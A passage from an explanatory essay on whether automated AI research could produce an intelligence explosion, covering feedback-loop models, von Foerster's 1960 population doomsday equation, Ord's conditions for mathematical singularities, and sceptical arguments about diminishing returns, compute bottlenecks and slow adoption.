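- Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. This would make r too low.
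- Economists have checked equations like Jones's against growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether they still hold when research labour multiplies many times over.

The size of r above 1 matters nearly as much as whether it is above 1. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Because b is close to 1, r and p are almost the same, at about 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and in about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. A year of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks. In this calculation, the asymptote falls about two months after progress reaches that speed.

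If r were 1.07 instead, with b = 1 and the same starting pace, each doubling would take about 95% as long as the last. Progress would take around seven years to become ten times as fast, and by then efficiency would have doubled about 47 times, a more than 100-trillion-fold improvement. Efficiency would very probably hit some limit before then. So growth with an r of 1.07 is technically explosive, but in practice it is closer to ordinary exponential growth than to the 17-month scenario.

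A value of 1.40 for a is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord describes a as at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Solomonoff did argue, in an afterthought to his essay, that one large machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts would share everything they knew, unlike human scientists, who have to talk to each other. But Ho and Whitfill's data are about human authors, to whom this argument doesn't apply. It seems more likely that some of the apparent productivity came from growing compute, in which case the 17-month figure is too short.

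### More researchers or better ones

All of these calculations are about efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much of the work that AI could already do. The model does not represent AI becoming more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better investment.

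Chan and colleagues try to include intelligence by letting A stand for the efficiency of training. A company with a fixed number of chips could then train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. To keep the same equation, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, which they admit is questionable.

Tadepalli thinks it is a mistake to start by representing research labour as a single number. The standard equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and he is surely right that more students wouldn't help with a problem that none of them can solve.

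Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Neither helps for long without the other. Suppose that AI can do half the tasks and that its labour on them is free and unlimited. People still have to do the other half, and under his main assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another, research can go at most about six times as fast as it would with people alone. If capability rises and efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

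Ord's lower bound therefore applies only once AI can do every part of AI research. Until then, the cost of running AI could fall rapidly while research speeds up only modestly.

In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both capability and efficiency are above 1. He estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, this horizon has doubled about every 131 days on METR's tasks. He attributes slightly under half of this growth to software, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work that only people could do. The resulting return is 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. On these estimates, AI is learning to do new research tasks more than fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, but it is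 still unclear whether its labour is getting cheaper fast enough.

He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out the compute for training and experiments.

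The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ about tenfold. The companies that build AI models could narrow that range. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

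## Does a singularity in a model predict a date?

A feedback model with an exponent above 1 has a vertical asymptote at a specific date, which can look like a project's completion date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that the world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. A month before that date, the population was about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

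### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population would then be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its percentage growth rate would rise with its size.

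They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that anyone can get a rough answer by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve.

Under this formula the doubling time is always about half of the time left. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. (The paper prints a doubling time of 0.445 of the time left, but its own general formula gives 0.50.)

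The fitted date had an error of 5.5 years either way, giving a range from May 2021 to May 2032. Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a report from *Science*, explains that he looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday.

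The next table compares the formula with the actual population. Most of the actual figures come from Hart's *News just in* (2026), which gives the years when the population reached one, two, four and eight billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

The forecast held up much better than the public health expert Harold Dorn expected. In 1962 he predicted that it would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), considers its predictions remarkably accurate until about 1993, when the population began to fall behind them. But according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994.

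But this good record is partly an accident. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the formula required, so the actual total moved ahead of the formula's. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that growth peaked in the 1960s. From 1974 to 2022 it averaged about 1.5%, while the formula required 1.9% in 1974 and 3% in 1994. The totals agreed in the early 1990s because the formula's total was catching up with the actual one and was about to overtake it. The formula's failure could have been seen much earlier in the growth rate than in the total.

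The prediction failed because people had fewer children. Hart reports that annual births per 1,000 people have fallen from 32 in 1960 to 16 now, and that the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen complains that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have smaller families. That is true of the equation, but von Foerster's paper ends by proposing smaller families. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would keep the population steady as a thermostat does a temperature, and calculates that this would mean roughly halving the birth rate.

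Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect an infinite population. Their subtitle is conditional, with the population approaching infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two millennia. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). By his account, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's limits stopped it.

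Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the figures available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the uncertainty was down to about ten years. A project forecast also gets more precise as the work nears its end, but here the precision improved even though there was no event to predict. That should worry anyone who now fits curves to AI progress. The error of 5.5 years measured only how well the data fixed the constants in the formula, assuming that the formula would stay true.

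"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" contains some evidence that its population formula wouldn't hold all the way to that date, because it also applies the formula to the past. The formula gives a plausible-sounding 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper comments that its assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

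### Other ways to read the same history

Michael Kremer's model of population growth, which also has an asymptote, assumes that more people have more ideas and that better technology supports more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer tested this by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions, which had more people to begin with, had developed better technology and denser populations by the time Europeans arrived. This comparison is better evidence for a feedback loop than a good fit is, because it tests the mechanism as well as the shape of the curve.

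Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) uses similar evidence but describes the world economy as passing through three long periods of roughly exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth speeds up when a new mode replaces an old one, then settles at the new rate, so there is no date at which the model's output becomes infinite. Hanson tentatively suggested that another mode might appear within a century and that output might then double in days, but there are only two past transitions to support this.

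David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't take this literally either, and treated the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady growth in recent decades suggests.

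These accounts can disagree about the future because past data can fit more than one of them. Suppose one forecaster describes a quantity with the curve 100/(100 − t). Another treats it as the sum of two parts. The first part starts at about 98% of the total and grows by 0.95% a year, and the second starts at about 2% and grows by 6.4% a year.

| Year | Curve with an asymptote | Sum of two exponentials |
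|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 11.4 |
| 100 | no value | 12.0 |

For the first 75 years the two curves never differ by more than about 1.3%, and nobody knows the population of ancient Rome or the ancient world that accurately. After that, one grows toward infinity as it approaches year 100, while the other settles into doubling every 11 years.

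Forecasters who agree on the asymptote can still disagree about its date. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust von Foerster's constants, and notes that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That fit is judged by eye, a looser standard than the 1960 paper used, but it moves the date by more than 70 years.

Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth can accept all of this and still argue that history supports them. In Kremer's account, growth accelerated for as long as better technology led to more people, and the acceleration stopped once richer people began to have fewer children. AI could restore that feedback, because a company with more money can run more copies of an AI. I think this is a reasonable argument for expecting acceleration, but it doesn't support any particular date.

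### Infinitely many turns

Slashdot relays another objection from demographers to the doomsday equation. The doubling time of the human population could get much shorter, but it couldn't fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula gives a nine-month doubling time in May 2025, when the population would be about 120 billion, and biologically impossible growth after that.

Von Foerster and colleagues counted roughly 100 generations between the time of Christ and their own, and about three more before doomsday, the date when their equation makes the population infinite. If every couple has a finite number of children, three generations cannot produce an infinite population, so the equation must fail before that date. This is easy to miss because the equation treats growth as continuous, as if each baby started adding to the birth rate the moment it was born.

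In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes the same kind of correction for AI. An improved AI system can help build the next one only once it is running, so the loop advances in turns. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time.

Suppose a capability starts at 1 and increases once a year by the square of its current level. It reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If it instead grows continuously, at a yearly rate equal to the square of its level, it reaches infinity rather than 2 at the end of the first year.

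Shorter turns bring the two versions closer together. If each turn takes a tenth of a year and adds a tenth of the square of the current level, the level is about 6 at the end of the first year and above 16,000 half a year later. It is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of turns fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

If every turn takes at least some minimum time, there is no asymptote, however much each turn adds. An asymptote requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the turns have to keep getting shorter, quickly enough that their total duration is finite.

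How quickly generation times shrink matters. If the nth generation takes 1/2ⁿ years in one process and 1/n years in another, both generation times shrink towards zero, but the first shrinks faster.

| Turns completed | Years taken if the nth turn takes 1/2ⁿ | Years taken if the nth turn takes 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | just under 1 | 7.5 |
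| 1,000,000 | just under 1 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | just under 1 | 21.3 |

If the nth turn takes 1/2ⁿ years, each turn uses half of the time remaining in the year, so all the turns together take exactly one year. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit. The third and fourth turns together take more than half a year (1/3 + 1/4), as do the next four, the next eight, and so on for ever. By the billionth turn, the AI builds its successor in about 0.03 seconds, but there is still no date by which infinitely many turns will be complete.

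Ord proves that a process of this kind has a mathematical singularity if it meets two conditions, and that it has none if it fails either of them:

- **The generation times have a finite sum.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps.
- **The capability gains have an infinite sum.** This is the boundlessness condition.

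If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations occur before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below some ceiling no matter how many generations there are. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, all the generations finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

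The gains can all be the same size, or even shrink as 1/n, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no limit. The generation times can also shrink more slowly than by halving. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked on a similar model, noticed that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes a year, the next three take 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and all the generations together take about 1.64 years. A speed-up of n times is too slow, because the generation times then follow the 1/n column of the table, and their sum has no limit.

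Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other, as two examples from Ord show. In the first, which has no singularity, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth turn, which finishes after about two years, takes it to a number with 620 digits. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years, which is very slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability. This process has a singularity a little over 100 years from the start, but after 50 years capability has risen by only about 69.

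For practical purposes, the process without a singularity is the more explosive of the two. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens at the very end of an idealised process, and may have little to do with growth in the years people care about.

### Why explosive growth without an asymptote is the default

In the power-law model, any exponent above 1 gives an asymptote, so all super-exponential growth in that model is singular. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. If A grows at a speed of A times the logarithm of A, it grows faster than any exponential but has no asymptote, because the time taken by the nth doubling shrinks only roughly as 1/n for later doublings, and those times have no finite sum.

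Such an equation could describe AI if A were the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total, perhaps because they learned a little from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But among continuous equations, it falls in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth, and a small change in the returns to research would move a process out of that range.

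If the feedback loop advances in discrete generations, the narrow range of cases in which growth is super-exponential but not singular widens to include most cases. Growth is super-exponential whenever the gain per generation rises more than in proportion to the current level, but it reaches a singularity only if the generation time also falls to zero fast enough. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes it good at research. If nothing else changes, the gains from rewriting it should soon run out.

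Even if the doubling time of AI capability is already falling towards zero, that does not imply a singularity. In the example where each yearly turn adds the square of the current level, the fifth turn multiplies capability by 1,807, which is equivalent to doubling about every 34 days. The doubling time will keep shrinking towards zero, but there is no singularity because each turn still takes a year. A doubling time depends on both how long a turn takes and how much it achieves, and only the length of the turn matters for Ord's first condition.

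### Four phases

If generation times fall for a while and then reach a floor, the result is a sequence of phases. Ord describes a version in which every turn raises capability by the same percentage:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This is the super-exponential phase.
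3. The turns can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches some limit and levels off.

Suppose each turn raises capability by 10%. The first turn takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the turns can keep getting shorter indefinitely, together they take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 years. Now suppose instead that no turn can take less than a month.

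| Year | Capability with no floor | Capability with a floor of one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 9.9 | 60 | 21 |
| 9.99 | 490 | 23 |
| 10 | no value | 23 |
| 12 | no value | 229 |

The two columns are identical for nine years. A curve with an asymptote would fit those years very well, and a forecaster who used it would be right to say that something was going to happen around year 10. Shortly after year 9, the turns shorten to one month and capability settles into roughly tripling every year. Nothing special happens on the date of the asymptote, when capability is 23 times its starting level. A year later, it is about 73 times the starting level.

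A forecast of "infinity in year 10" is therefore wrong, but that does not mean the forecaster was worried about nothing. Capability that triples every year is very different from capability that rises by 10% a year. Ord similarly points out that AI research could reach dangerous speeds without a singularity.

World population went through something like this, with a short third phase or none. Its growth rate climbed for centuries and peaked in the 1960s. Hart notes that the population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four and another 48 to reach eight, and calls this a slowdown to "merely exponential growth". The two doubling times are equal partly by coincidence, since the growth rate was mostly rising during the first and falling during the second. The best estimates now show the population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

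### What a few months of data can show

A rising growth rate implies a singularity under the power-law model, but not in general. Ord illustrates this with growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate of some measure of AI capability keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows a curve like e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This curve gets steeper forever but has a finite value in every month.

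Several other futures also begin with the same three months. Here are four, with capability starting at 1:

| What happens after month 3 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls back to 20%, then 10%, then stops | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Growth stays at 30% a month | 8.3 | 18 |
| Growth rises by ten points every month | 34 | 310 |
| Each turn adds 30% and takes 10% less time than the last, starting from a month | 24 | no value |

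Only the bottom row is singular, with its asymptote at month 12. At month 9 it is behind the row above it, which has no asymptote, so a forecaster with nine months of perfect measurements would think the wrong process was the explosive one.

Better data from a limited period could not confirm or rule out singular growth unless the forecaster already had good reason to assume a particular equation. Both of Ord's conditions are about infinite sums, and after any finite number of turns, later turns can still make the sum finite or infinite. Growth can therefore be slow for a while before a singularity, or very fast before it levels off.

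This result is about certainty, so Ord still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against one. He also recommends looking at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He therefore sensibly suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from problems with checkable answers. If a company's generation time had fallen from a year to four months, it would be useful to know what takes up the four months and whether any of it could go faster.

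Some measures can become infinite harmlessly, such as the average time between a system's mistakes once it stops making any. For anything else, the date of the asymptote is the latest date on which the equation could still be right, rather than a completion date like the opening of a bridge. The equation may fail long before then. Von Foerster's formula for population growth could not have held past November 2026. Biological limits would have made its predictions impossible by the spring of 2025, and the actual growth rate had departed from it half a century earlier.

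## What could keep the loop from running away?

A model that predicts infinite capability at a finite date must stop being accurate before that date, but this could happen after capability has risen by a fifth or after it has risen a millionfold. Most sceptics expect the feedback to weaken early, because research in other fields has become harder over time and they see little reason for AI to be different.

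### Good's argument, step by step

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated I. J. Good's argument as three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

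The philosopher Chalmers deliberately set loose timescales, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years. He also assumed that no disaster, ban or loss of interest would get in the way.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Copying a human brain in software might produce one, but a more accurate copy would be no smarter. Machine learning is more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

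The third premise is that the explosion happens. If people build an AI 10% more intelligent than they are, which builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the 49th AI will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started it. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In this example, the thesis only has to hold for 49 generations.

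But if the 10% improvement leads to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the series can continue indefinitely and never get more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers mentions two other ways the thesis could fail. There could be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

He also showed that the argument works without any general notion of intelligence. It needs only an ability, plausibly programming, that lets systems build others with more of that ability. But a series of ever better programmers might gain very little in other abilities, such as political judgement. Reed disputes a similar step, from the full automation of AI research to a superintelligence that is good at everything. Reed argues that an AI can get good at a kind of problem only by working on such problems, and that many of them arise only through slow interaction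 with the real world.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality was thin. He pointed to Alan Turing, who he thought was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right on both counts. One example can't support a claim about dozens of generations, so the case for an explosion has to rest on evidence about how research results change as researchers get better.

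### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks the claim is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, and that the record of research is evidence against it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch.

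His examples come from several fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, the amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't prevent these diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

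The difficulty is real, but it doesn't settle whether a loop can run away. New drugs and new varieties of wheat don't do research, so those fields had no comparable loop. Moore's law is a better test, and its figures are less discouraging than they first appear. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If the chips themselves had supplied the research labour, in proportion to their transistors, the returns to research would have been about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

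Thorstad uses the same 18-fold figure against Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an explosion, which wrongly assumed that Moore's law had needed only a constant amount of effort. Correcting this changes little. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, the exponent in the feedback model falls from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives an asymptote.

Estimates of the returns to AI software research are mostly much closer to 1 than to 5, so ideas getting harder to find could well keep the loop from running away there.

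Thorstad's other, more damaging correction to Bostrom is that better hardware doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

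For chess and Go, the straight line partly reflects the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. So neither Thorstad's straight lines nor an exponential curve on another scale would settle whether an explosion will happen. It would be more useful to measure how much sooner a better AI finds the next improvement, which chess ratings and transistor counts don't show.

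### What if AI can speed up only part of the work?

If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to algorithms, and it applies to research too.

Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and the other half choosing questions and interpreting results, and only the coding can be automated. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would have only twice as much time for the other work, and so could finish only twice as many projects.

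If every project needs a fixed amount of code, as in this example, researchers who complete twice as many projects should write twice as much code. But Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Some of the increase comes from AI, which often uses more lines than a person would for the same function, and some from people writing programs that they wouldn't previously have bothered with. Unless these account for a fourfold difference, extra code must be replacing some of the researchers' other work. For example, a researcher can try five versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best.

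The same question arises about researchers and compute. A laboratory with 100 ideas and enough chips to test ten a month needs ten months to test them all. More researchers can cut that to one month if careful thought can rule out 90 of the ideas beforehand. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without running it, the testing takes ten months however many researchers there are.

Economists describe the range between these extremes with a number called the elasticity of substitution. The next table shows what happens when research labour increases 100-fold and compute stays the same, assuming the two start out equally important.

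| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 (neither can replace the other) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| Infinite (either can replace the other completely) | 50.5 |

Below 1, even infinite labour gives only a limited speed-up. At 0.5 the limit is exactly 2, so the hundredfold increase already gives nearly all of the possible speed-up.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure this number. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace staff with compute, they should buy so much more compute that it takes up a larger share of their spending. Its share did rise, and the resulting estimate is 2.58, which makes researchers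 and compute good substitutes.

But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the largest models have kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of the best models instead of the raw amount of compute. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The new estimate was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

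The two estimates have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on the returns to research, as it did in the equations without experiments. If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

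Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could therefore be badly wrong. On the other hand, allowing for the size of the models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

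AI might also need fewer large experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of full size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. A fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't remove the bottleneck, because labour can still grow faster than compute. But if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments, compute would hold research back less and less.

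### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the delays to come mostly from outside the laboratory. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely adopted. They expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

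This is a strong argument about how soon AI will transform the economy, but a weaker one about the research loop, which runs inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a system that an AI company starts using on the day it works. Slow adoption could still slow the loop indirectly, because AI companies need customers or investors to pay for their chips.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who is generally optimistic about new technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop is one in which each improvement leads to another of the same size, then each improvement now leads to one only 10% to 20% as large. Feedback would eventually add a total of 11% to 25% to the effect of the original improvement. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than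 nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability speeds up research by less, and that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

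The last of these has held up least well, because METR's report of an acceleration at Anthropic came out less than six weeks after Naam's essay. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, but they accept that progress has accelerated. According to Smith, they argue that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

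Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to dismiss, but it describes the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. If AI can do half of a job instantly, the job gets at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is 100 times. A loop can therefore look weak for most of the way to full automation and then strengthen quickly. Naam could reply that the last tasks will be the hardest to automate. That is probably true, but it would delay an explosion rather than rule it out.

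The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI will improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Smith quotes Patel's explanation that AI improves very fast wherever it can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research offers such problems. The comparison works well for tasks such as making training code run faster, but less well for ideas that need a large training run to test, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also concedes to critics that current models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

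### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

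Twenty of the 25 also named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least 11 people therefore had technical doubts about explosive growth but still considered the automation of research a severe risk. It is reasonable to hold both views, since research could become too fast for people to supervise even if it doesn't speed up without limit. The worry that people and institutions would adapt too slowly came up in 17 interviews.

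Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail, and some thought academic culture rewarded scepticism. The sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

These numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues recruited partly from people who had published on self-improvement and partly through personal recommendations, and most people they invited didn't take part. The interviews are also more than a year old. Researchers said that evidence such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of new algorithms would change their minds, and AI has since gone well beyond competition mathematics. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that by September 2026, the neural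 network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

### Where an explosion would stop

Even a loop that runs away at first will eventually reach a limit. Four are likely candidates.

| Ceiling | What runs short | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips to run AI and test its ideas | Better chip designs and new factories |
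| Algorithms | Ways to get more from the same chips | Nothing, once AI reaches the best possible method |
| Data | Problems to learn from, and reliable answers to them | Experiments and practical use, often at the speed of the outside world |
| Energy | Electricity, and ways to remove heat from chips | New power stations and more efficient chips |

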